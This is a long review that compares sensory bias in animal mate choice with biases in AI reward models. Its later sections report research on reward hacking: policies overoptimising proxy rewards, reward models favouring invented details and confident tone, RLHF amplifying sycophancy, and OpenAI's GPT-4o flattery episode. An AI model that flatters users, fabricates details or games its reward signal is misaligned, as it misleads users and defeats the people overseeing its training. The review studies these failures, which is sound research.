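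If Ord is right about size, the same bias has also produced different traits in different fishes. Male sailfin mollies have an enormous dorsal fin, and male mosquitofish have a large gonopodium (the fin that transfers sperm). Ord interprets both as other ways of looking big. A biologist who knew only that females preferred large males could have predicted that males would evolve to look larger, but not which fin would grow.

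### Túngara frogs

The male túngara frog's call begins with a "whine" that lasts about 400 milliseconds and falls from roughly 900 to 400 Hz. He can add one or more "chucks", which *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal* describes as bursts of 10 to 20 milliseconds at around 2,300 Hz. Females prefer calls with chucks by about five to one.

The case for a pre-existing bias began with the frog's ear, which has separate organs for low and high sounds. In *Sexual selection for sensory exploitation in the frog Physalaemus pustulosus*, Ryan, Fox and Wilczynski (1990) compared the tuning of the high-frequency organ in túngara frogs and in a related species whose males never add chucks to their calls. The tuning was much the same in both, so it seemed to have evolved before the chuck. Ryan and Stanley Rand then added chucks to recordings of the other species' whine.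 According to *Development of Communication Behaviour*, females of that species preferred the whines with chucks to their own males' normal calls.

Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, disputed both the ancestral preference and the sense-organ explanation for it, which together had looked like a nearly complete case. Ron found that a flaw in earlier experiments had drastically increased the energy of the modified calls, so females may have been choosing the more powerful sound rather than the chuck itself.

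Ron's reconstruction from new choice tests indicated that the group's common ancestor had no preference for chucks, and that the preference evolved twice, together with the chuck. There was also evidence against explaining the preference by the ear's sensitivity. Calls with and without chucks had about the same energy at the frequencies to which the inner ear is sensitive, and Ron found that a call that stimulated the ear more was not necessarily more attractive. Attractiveness apparently depends on how the brain processes a sound as well as on how strongly the ear responds.

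Like the original reconstruction, Ron's depends on a small group of living species, and further tests could change it again. Biologists still cite the chuck as a leading example of a pre-existing bias, but it no longer deserves that position. Phelps and colleagues' finding that females respond to a reconstructed ancestral call doesn't depend on the chuck.

### Prey and predators

Some of the clearest evidence that a signal triggers an older response comes from a water mite, *Neumania papillator*. It waits on water plants with its front legs raised and grabs small crustaceans when it feels their vibrations. A courting male trembles his legs near a female. She often turns and clutches him as if he were prey, then lets him go, and he deposits packets of sperm in front of her.

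In 1991 Heather Proctor proposed that the trembling of courting male mites imitates the vibrations of prey. If so, hungry females should respond more than well-fed ones, and they did. The test is good because hunger has an obvious connection to catching prey but no obvious connection to judging males. In 1992 Proctor compared related mites and found that their family tree was compatible with hunting by vibration having evolved before the trembling. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, list the mites among the cases that appear to support a pre-existing bias, but caution that some of these studies took too little account of how the species are related.

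Fiddler crabs live on open mud or sand, where birds hunt them, and a female looking for a mate must leave her burrow and walk among courting males. In some American species, males build a mud pillar or a hood of sand beside their burrows. John Christy has argued that these structures work as sensory traps that exploit an older response to danger: a female crossing open ground runs towards upright objects because they may offer cover, and a pillar or hood leads her to the male's burrow. Experiments that raised the apparent risk of attack made both kinds of structure more attractive, as the hypothesis predicts.

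The crab's claw may exploit a related bias. On a flat shore, most things that rise above a crab's horizon are potential predators, and a male's raised claw enters the same part of the female's view. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* reports on 28 filmed visits by females in *Uca terpsichores*, the hood-building species, and compares each chosen male with his nearest neighbour. Chosen males did not differ from their neighbours in size or in how they moved their claws. This fits the idea that waving mainly guides the female to a burrow and gives her little information about the male. But 28 visits are too few to rule out moderate differences, and too few males had hoods to draw any conclusion about hoods.

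Chou and Backwell (2016), in *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males*, separated guidance from mate choice by testing female banana fiddler crabs that were already carrying eggs. These females cannot mate, but they sometimes lose their burrows and walk among the males in search of another. Chou and Backwell gave them, and females that were looking for mates, a choice between two robotic claws.

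When one claw waved four times as fast as the other, females looking for mates chose the faster one by 35 to 9, and egg-carrying females chose it by 24 to 10. Egg-carrying females cannot mate, so the preference for faster waving probably has some other use, such as finding the nearest burrow quickly. When both claws waved at the same speed but one started slightly earlier, females looking for mates chose the leader by 40 to 20. Egg-carrying females chose it by 21 to 13, which was not statistically significant. Chou and Backwell concluded that the preference for leaders probably evolved through mate choice.

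Those two results are close, at 67% and 62%, and the second might well have been significant with more crabs. A further trial supports the conclusion better. Chou and Backwell put one robot 10 cm from the female and the other at 20 cm. When the farther robot led instead of waving in time with the nearer one, its share of the choices rose from 4 of 21 to 12 of 22 among females looking for mates. Among egg-carrying females its share did not rise, going from 6 of 20 to 3 of 20. The species thus seems to have one preference that is useful outside mating and another that is not.

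### Guppies

Male guppies have orange spots, and in many populations females prefer males with more orange. Guppies also eat orange fruit that falls into their streams. Rodd and colleagues (2002) tested whether the mate preference might come from an interest in food by offering guppies small coloured discs. Both males and females responded more to orange discs than to other colours. In populations where guppies were more strongly attracted to the orange discs, females also preferred orange males more strongly. Attraction to the discs accounted for 94% of the variation between populations in female preference.

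That very close match gives the guppy the best evidence of any of these cases on Basolo's fourth criterion, but it doesn't show which preference came first. An attraction to orange fruit could have extended to mate choice, or an attraction to orange males could have extended to orange things in general. Greg Grether and colleagues reported in 2005 that the supply of carotenoids (the pigments in orange fruit) affects how both preferences develop, and that the two are genetically linked. With a genetic link, either preference could have given rise to the other.

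### Finches

Mizuno and Soma wanted to test for a bias across the estrildid finches, a family of birds. About a quarter of the 134 species have white dots in their plumage, often in both sexes, and their common ancestor very probably had none. If that ancestor already liked looking at white dots, perhaps because they resemble seeds, its living descendants should share the preference whether or not they have dots.

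Mizuno and Soma tested 95 birds of 12 species. Each bird spent an hour in a cage with two printed patterns, white dots and white stripes, and they counted how often it gazed at each. Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5% of their gazes at the dots, with a 95% interval from 50.7% to 70.3%. When the same birds had food, the estimate fell to 56.1% and the interval included 50%, so they may have had no preference. The results did not differ significantly by sex, by whether the diet included termites, or by whether the plumage had dots.

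The hypothesis predicts a preference that species share regardless of their own plumage. But the hungry test always came on the first day and the fed test on the second, so the birds may simply have lost interest in the dots. They had also eaten round seeds all their lives and could have learned to look for them. The tests used only two patterns, so they can't distinguish an attraction to dots from a dislike of stripes, and they measured gazing rather than mate choice.

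From these results, Mizuno and Soma estimate a 62.2% probability that the ancestor had a hunger-related preference for dots, and a 52.0% probability for fed birds. They reasonably call the first figure moderate, but the second is barely above chance.

### What the criteria leave out

In 2005 Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis argued in *Sensory bias as an explanation for the evolution of mate preferences* that even a case that met all four criteria would not explain why females have the preferences they do. They pointed out that biologists were using sensory bias to explain both why males evolve certain signals and not others, and how females' preferences evolve, including how strong they become.

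The argument uses a standard equation for how the average values of several traits change from one generation to the next:

Δz = Gβ + u

Here z lists the average of each trait, and Δz is the change in those averages. β lists how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait when the others stay the same. G records how much each trait varies genetically and how far genes for one trait tend to occur with genes for another. The last term, u, is any change due to mutations that push a trait in one direction.

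Take three traits: the female's preference p, the male's ornament t, and the response to food f. The equation for the preference is then

Δp = G(p,p) β(p) + G(p,t) β(t) + G(p,f) β(f) + u(p)

The first term is selection on the preference itself, which is positive if, for example, females with the preference get mates that provide better care. The second is the change in the preference caused by its association with the ornament. Females with a strong preference tend to mate with highly ornamented males, and their offspring inherit genes for both, so when the ornament spreads, the preference spreads with it. This is the basis of Ronald Fisher's runaway process, in which ornament and preference can drive each other to extremes. The third term is the change in the preference caused by selection on feeding, because some of the same genes affect both feeding and the preference.

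Rival theories of mate choice differ in which term matters most. If females benefit directly from their choice, it should be the first term, and in Fisher's process it is the second. A theory in which ornaments indicate good genes needs a further term for the association between the preference and genes for survival. In the sensory bias model, natural selection outside mating must cause nearly all of the preference's evolution. This selection usually enters through the third term, but if feeding and mate choice use exactly the same response, selection for feeding enters through the first. In either case, sexual selection on the preference, whether direct or through the ornament, must be negligible.

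The usual evidence doesn't establish that a signal evolved to exploit an existing bias, as an invented example shows. If the genetic covariance between preference and feeding, G(p,f), is 0.2 and the strength of selection on feeding, β(f), is 0.1, selection on feeding adds 0.02 to the preference each generation. If the corresponding values for the ornament, G(p,t) and β(t), are 0.1 and 0.3, the preference's association with the ornament adds 0.03. With all other terms at zero, sexual selection accounts for 60% of the preference's growth. A biologist studying this population would still find a real genetic link between food and mate choice, and might find relatives that have the same preference but lack the ornament.

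Fuller, Houle and Travis concluded that no existing study had shown sexual selection on the preference to be negligible. Basolo's criteria don't require measuring the strength of that selection. The guppy evidence, for instance, suggests that G(p,f) is not zero but doesn't establish the size of the second term. In Fuller's later neural networks, food preferences had only a weak effect on mate choice, which gives no reason to assume that the third term is usually large.

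Some of the evidence suggests that preferences change after a signal appears. Basolo concluded from the differences between green swordtails and *Priapella* that the bias for swords had changed in at least one of the two lineages. The change could have happened in either, so it need not be a response to swords. In Ron's reconstruction, the frogs' preference and the chuck evolved together, which is harder to reconcile with a preference that arose for unrelated reasons.

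The objection is weaker as an argument about origins. Before any male had a sword, no preference could become associated with variation in swords, so the second term was zero. If the ancestors of *Priapella* and swordtails already preferred swords, sexual selection for swords cannot have produced that preference, but sexual selection for another trait could have. For example, if the bias was originally for large mates, it may have evolved entirely through mate choice. It would still be a receiver bias in the sense used here, because it would be older than the sword, but it would not fit the sensory bias model, which requires an origin outside mating.

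The standard that Fuller, Houle and Travis set is also very hard to meet, because nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on a fish's preferences a million years ago. That is a good reason to be modest about what the comparative studies have shown, but their failure to show that sexual selection was negligible is not evidence that it was large.

### What to assume by default

When the evidence fits several explanations, it matters which one biologists assume by default. In 2010 Richard Prum proposed a null model, an explanation that researchers should reject before accepting a more elaborate one. He chose a mathematical version of Fisher's process that Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick had developed in the early 1980s. In this model, ornaments and preferences evolve together because they are genetically associated, and an ornament need not reveal anything about the male's health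 or genes. Prum was mainly objecting to the assumption that every ornament advertises quality.

Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, suggested receiver bias itself as a different null model. They argued that a bias is enough to start and sustain an ornament's exaggeration, even if the preference never changes and has no genetic association with the ornament. Their model therefore assumes less than Prum's. But their definition of receiver bias includes anything that skews a response, even what an animal learns during its life, and this breadth makes the explanation hard to reject.

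The two proposals make different predictions in a simple case. If a fixed bias drives the ornament's evolution, the ornament should change while the preference stays the same. In a runaway process, the preference should become stronger as the ornament grows. Ron's findings in frogs fit better with the preference and ornament having evolved together. The attraction of *Priapella* females to swords fits a preference that existed without the ornament, though it is little evidence of what happened to preferences after swords appeared. Neither proposal should be the default null model for every species.

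The evidence supports the claim that receivers' existing biases affect which signals succeed. The mites, crabs and guppies show that signals can draw on responses to food or danger, and *Priapella* provides fairly good evidence of a preference older than the ornament. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that such biases explain how preferences evolve or why some are so strong.

Reward models avoid much of this difficulty. Developers usually keep the reward model fixed while they train a policy against it, so the policy's outputs cannot change the reward model's biases during that run. The equation's term for sexual selection on the preference is then exactly zero. Researchers can also examine the reward model before policy training starts, whereas biologists cannot test the preferences of a swordtail's ancestor.

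## Do policies exploit biases that reward models already have?

Basolo's criteria for animal signals can become the plan of an experiment on reward models:

1. Prior bias: researchers measure the bias in the reward model before policy training starts.
2. New trait: the starting policy does not already show the trait that the bias favours.
3. Predicted drift: training against the reward model makes the trait more common.
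4. Removal: when researchers take the bias out of the reward model and train again, the drift disappears.

Removing the bias has no counterpart in Basolo's list, since nobody can rerun the evolution of swordtails without the preference. For policies, it is the most direct way to tell whether answers get longer after training because the reward model overrates length or because longer answers are better.

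The trait doesn't have to be new, only rare before training. In the exact solution to KL-penalised training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. Suppose that one answer in a thousand has the trait, and that such answers score one point above the rest. With β at 1, training raises their share to only about 0.3%, but if developers optimise harder by setting β to 0.1, it rises to about 96%.

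### Overoptimisation curves

By 2022 researchers had often noticed that too much training against a reward model made answers worse, but they had rarely measured the effect because people would have had to grade huge numbers of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers and always picked the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these choices and kept another 10,000 to check the proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

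They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the language model using the scores its answers receive. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and selects, from n answers to a prompt, the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and about 10 for 60,000.

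With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's gold score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

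With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n, the gold score is 0.6d − 0.1d². It peaks at 0.9 when d = 3 and returns to zero at d = 6, where the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones. Reaching the peak would take about 22,000 answers per prompt, and returning to zero would take about 12 quadrillion, which is too many to generate in practice.

Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, since each update starts from the policy that the last one left. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

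Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to a thousand answers, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it brought no measurable gain in gold score at any given divergence. That fits the earlier point that the penalty applies to improvement and exploitation alike, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

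Normally distributed noise alone would have shrunk the gain without turning it into a loss, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, as the policy moved towards answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. A biased receiver would produce this pattern, but the curves show only how much worse the answers became, which is not enough to identify a bias. The only trait the paper mentions is length. In other experiments with a similar set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

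Later work suggests that the curves apply more widely but are less complete than they seemed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that adjust the policy directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4's verdicts were used in place of true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a separate receiver, which is a small problem for the comparison with animals. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for often taking the proxy as given. It treats the policy's divergence and the supply of preference data as separate budgets, to examine how far a given amount of data can justify moving the policy.

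### Measuring biases before training

Researchers can find a specific bias by changing one feature of an answer and measuring how the score changes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models rewrite answers to add or remove a single feature, and averaged the difference in score. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time topped a leading benchmark for reward models.

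| Feature added | Change in score, wide mix of prompts | Change in score, requests for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.30 means judges should pick the version with a list about 91% of the time. On the wide mix of prompts, lists made almost no difference. A reward model can therefore look unbiased on average and still have a strong bias in one kind of conversation, much as a hungry water mite responds to vibrations that a well-fed one ignores.

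But a reward model may be right to score lists highly in a how-to guide. Wang and colleagues therefore count a feature as a bias only if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that have it while a stronger language model, acting as judge, picks the answer without it. They then automated the search for biases. One language model looks at scored answers and proposes features that might explain the scores. The program measures each proposed feature, keeps the most promising ones and requests variations on them.

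One line of proposals began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then moved to doubled words and then to extra spacing, ending with three spaces between every pair of words. On questions about politics, this spacing raised the reward model's score, although the judge almost never preferred it. Of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final test, 10 replicated on new prompts.

A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Answers with specific invented details scored 2.52 points higher than answers without them, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning a comparison, but the judge chose them 16% of the time.

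Other methods also find biases that nobody has specified in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate biases in another reward model from only 50 pairs of answers, including biases towards redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post from OpenAI, describes turning a reward model's scoring into a readable rubric. Such tools help test whether policies exploit existing biases, because researchers can record a bias before training and then check whether the policy exploits it. In the goblin case, OpenAI found the skewed signal only after the goblins had appeared.

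Researchers have discussed length bias more than any other, and its direction now depends on the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly three times that length. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and could prefer a wrong answer to a correct one that was too wordy. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

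All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer, the models scored the version without the phrase higher, even when the answer was wrong. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training a policy against such a score rewards it for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

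### The highest-scoring words

Tinbergen could test gull chicks only with the models he had thought of making, but a reward model can be tested on every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as a unit. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" These vocabularies contained between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

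Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "felicity". Also near the top was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The model built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, possibly because those words had often appeared in rejected answers in the training data.

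These single words are not clearly supernormal stimuli, since "love" is a reasonable answer to the question. Longer answers come closer to being supernormal. There are too many multi-token sequences to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps swapping tokens to raise the score. For the Gemma model, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6, and "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text, scored about 9.0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means judges should choose the version with asterisks almost 99% of the time. The gull chicks' responses to separate features seemed to add up in a similar way.

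When the algorithm searched for answers of about twenty tokens to a slightly different question, it found a high-scoring one that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The answer strings together warm, emphatic and friendly words with little grammar. Christian and colleagues call such sequences "superstimuli", after the images that most strongly activate parts of computer vision networks.

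This search is the closest equivalent to the striped rod in research on reward models, and it is more thorough than anything biologists have managed. But an algorithm that swaps tokens can find strings that a policy may never produce. A trained language model gives ungrammatical strings a tiny probability, and a KL penalty helps to keep it tiny. So although the search shows that these peaks in reward exist, it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

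### Biases that come from people

If raters favour a trait, a reward model that copies them faithfully will favour it too. The best-supported example is agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy on human preferences.) Raters may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake.

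Human raters are receivers too, and their choices are better evidence of such biases than what they say they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features raised the ratings. People's written feedback was more informative, since those who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

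The comparisons can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, for superficial features that predict which answer is which. Headings helped distinguish the two in the factual questions, and in the mathematics questions, an opening that sounded like a teacher predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. A reward model could therefore do well on such questions partly by rewarding presentation, and its benchmark score would not reveal this.

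People can also stop noticing the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because reward models give high scores to invented detail. If so, the policy exploits a weakness that the reward model shares with its human judges. Human graders would then be poor gold scorers, because they would rate the misleading answers as improvements.

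Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

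User approval was part of both the reward and the check on the result. A user preference for agreeable answers could therefore raise the reward for them and also make the result look like a success. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode is only weak evidence on the adapted test. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but did not report measuring a bias in its reward signals beforehand. Withdrawing the update undid every change at once, so its success in ending the flattery doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI also saw signs that the model's memory of past conversations, which is unrelated to a reward model, sometimes made the flattery worse.

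### Biases that reward models add

Other biases come from ordinary text rather than from the raters. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons, so it starts with whatever the language model had already learned. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom". They gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half of them positive, like the original, and half negative, such as one about "the worst thing ever". On the positive versions, reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed on the negative versions. The original Llama and Gemma models showed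 the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

The researchers then trained one reward model from each family on identical comparisons with identical settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to close the gap between the Llama and Gemma models, but a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The raters can't have caused these gaps, because the reward models being compared learned from the same judgements.

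This closely parallels the response of túngara frogs to a reconstructed ancestral call. In both cases, the recogniser's past still affects its preferences despite current selection or training. This also supports the idea that training examples do not fully determine how a recogniser responds.

The ten reward models in the 2025 study had another bias, probably inherited from the language models they were built on. Most scored common words higher than rare ones, and for some this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. The models' rankings also matched each other better than they matched people's. On a website where visitors choose between pairs of items, "Universe" came first out of more than 7,000, but the reward models ranked it about 320th on average. The visitors were not the people whose judgements trained the reward models, so some of this gap may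 come from differences between the two groups.

Newer reward models seem to penalize long answers because developers tried to correct the older bias toward them. The preference for three spaces between words probably doesn't reflect anyone's taste. It may be an accident of training, like the hidden preferences in small neural networks, though the experiment doesn't establish its origin.

### Does a measured bias predict the drift?

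Shapira and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, for agreement with a user's false belief. They begin with a result that holds for any trait. In the exact solution to KL-penalised training, the change in how often the trait appears is

change = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, r is its score, and Z is the average of exp(r/β). The covariance, taken over the starting policy's answers, measures whether answers with the trait tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). Training thus makes a trait more common exactly when it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers, with extra weight on the very highest.

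That extra weight can make an average misleading. Suppose that half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, while every answer that corrects the user scores 0.5. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.05. With gentle training, at β = 10, agreement falls from 50% to about 49%. With stronger training, at β = 1, it rises to 60%, because the few answers that score 5 now get much more weight. A reward model can therefore pass a test of its average bias and still make the policy more biased under strong optimisation.

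Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

They then split the questions by the direction of this bias and applied best-of-n sampling. Larger values of n made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely where it had favoured correction. The prediction held in both directions, which is much better evidence than a general rise in agreement would have been. They had also measured the bias on answers from a different language model, so the prediction was not tested on the same answers used to measure the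 bias.

Best-of-n is an easy test, however, because the same reward model scored the answers in the first step and selected them in the second, and the language model never changed. Shapira and colleagues did compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, and it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterwards. But they reported this for all the questions together, not separately for each direction of bias. Since the reward model had favoured correction on most questions, a simple count would have predicted less agreement. The rise may have come from a minority of questions with large effects or from something else in the training.

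### Taking the bias out

Researchers can alter a bias inside a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues record the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers h, for padded answers and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then replace h with

h − (p · h)p

which deletes the part of the activity that lies along p and leaves the rest alone. This reduced the biases for and against length without making the reward model less accurate. It also worked for expressions of uncertainty and for the order in which answers appear. Sycophancy resisted it, as did a tendency to score answers by how closely they resemble the style of particular language models, presumably because no single direction captures either.

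Formatting seems to be one of the easier cases. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found formatting-related features mostly in the early layers, and they were similar across reward models. Suppressing these features raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on a benchmark's hard questions, where the better answer is often formatted more plainly.

The test requires a change in the policy's drift as well as a corrected score. For agreement, there is some evidence of such a change. Shapira and colleagues report that in 2024 Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward, and that best-of-n sampling then produced less sycophancy. But a large enough penalty on agreement will reduce it whatever caused it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would keep agreement at its starting level. Training with that penalty would be a fairer test, but they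 have not tried it.

In the 2024 study of methods without a separate reward model, a correction for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer gain from padding its answers may exploit another weakness. If so, removing a bias could stop the drift towards one trait while true reward keeps falling, so experiments need to measure both.

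| Trait | Bias measured first | Rare at the start | Drift as predicted | Removal stops the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistakes | Yes | No | Yes, with best-of-n | Partly shown |
| Length | Yes | Not shown | Plausible | Not shown |
| Bold text and lists | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Highest-scoring sequences | Yes | Very likely | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Partly | No prior prediction | Only by undoing everything |

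The evidence that reward models have biases before any policy exploits them is now strong, and much better than the equivalent evidence for most animals. There is also good evidence that policies drift towards reward models' existing bias for agreement, but little evidence that they drift towards existing biases for most other traits.

Shared ancestry could make even a well-run experiment hard to interpret, as it did with the platyfishes. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same family of language models. If a Llama policy trained against a Llama reward model talks a lot about freedom, it may have learned to do so from the reward, or both models may have inherited the tendency from a common base model.

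Using reward models from different families could avoid this problem. Researchers could train two copies of the same Gemma policy, one against a reward model built on Llama and the other against one built on Gemma, with both reward models trained on the same comparisons. If the bias matters, the copy trained against the Llama model should move further towards words about achievement when asked what the greatest thing is. Both copies would start identical, so ancestry could not explain a difference between them. Christian and colleagues have already trained such pairs of reward models, measured how they differ and published them, so only the policy training remains.

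## How do receivers adapt when a signal harms them?

Unlike a reward model that developers hold fixed during training, animal receivers can evolve while senders are exploiting them. If responding to a signal lowers a female's fitness, and females differ genetically in how they respond, selection should favour those that lose the least fitness. This suggests that receivers will change, but it doesn't predict how. A female splitfin that misses meals because of yellow tails could become harder to excite, or learn to tell tails from larvae. She could also keep chasing tails if every alternative would lower her fitness more.

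### Raising the threshold

In 1998 Brett Holland and William Rice proposed the chase-away model, in which females become harder to stimulate and males evolve stronger signals in response. Males often gain from extra matings even when females do not, so a signal that exploits a female bias may lead females to mate too often, or with males they would do better to avoid. Females that need more stimulation before they respond are harmed less, so the average threshold for responding rises. Ordinary males then fail to reach it, and selection favours males with exaggerated signals.

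An invented example shows why this process is easy to miss. Suppose a female's response equals the male's signal minus her threshold. The signal starts at 5 and the threshold at 3, so the response is 2. A response of 1 would be best for her. Females evolve a threshold of 4, males evolve a signal of 6, and the response is 2 again. After ten such rounds, the signal is 15 and the threshold is 13. A biologist who watched these females only with their own males would still measure a response of 2. But the females would now ignore the original signal of 5, and a female from the original population would respond to the new males at 12.

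A good test is therefore to show the same signal to females with different histories. This can also distinguish the chase-away model from Fisher's runaway process, because females' attraction to an ornament of a given size weakens over time in the first and strengthens in the second.

Decorated crickets allow a test of this kind. The male gives the female an edible gift along with his sperm, and she leaves the sperm alone while she eats the gift. In *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour*, researchers let crickets evolve in populations with either too many males or too many females, then gave females gifts from their own kind of population or the other kind. Females from the male-biased populations fed for longer than females from the female-biased ones when the gifts came from their own kind of population, but for less time when the gifts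 were swapped. The simplest explanation is that males in the male-biased populations had evolved a more manipulative gift. The female's own evolutionary history also had a significant effect on how long she fed, which the study treats as consistent with other cases of female resistance.

Those other cases mostly involve physical harm. Female water striders have evolved abdominal spines that help prevent harmful struggles before mating, and female seed beetles have evolved thicker ducts that limit damage from the male's spiny genitalia. These cases show that conflict between the sexes can produce counter-adaptations, but they don't show that receivers evolve a higher threshold for responding to a signal.

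In a 2006 review, Göran Arnqvist argued that a signal that exploits a female's senses will often harm her at first, and that resisting it will often harm her too, because she still needs the original response to find food or avoid predators. He noted that biologists had very little direct data on either harm. Without those data, the chase-away model is a plausible but unproven account of what happens after exploitation begins.

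### Telling tails from larvae

The downside of resistance is easy to see in splitfins. In 2005 Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramírez compared six species, some with bright yellow tail bands and some with faint bands or none. They tested whether the bands helped males attract females, whether fish treated the bands as food, and how the bands harmed males.

In the mating test, each female could visit two males of similar size, one with a more conspicuous band. If a species had no band or only a faint one, the researchers painted a band on with nail varnish. Females of all six species spent more time near the more conspicuous male, so the attraction seems to be older than the bands. It was about as strong in species with elaborate bands as in species without them.

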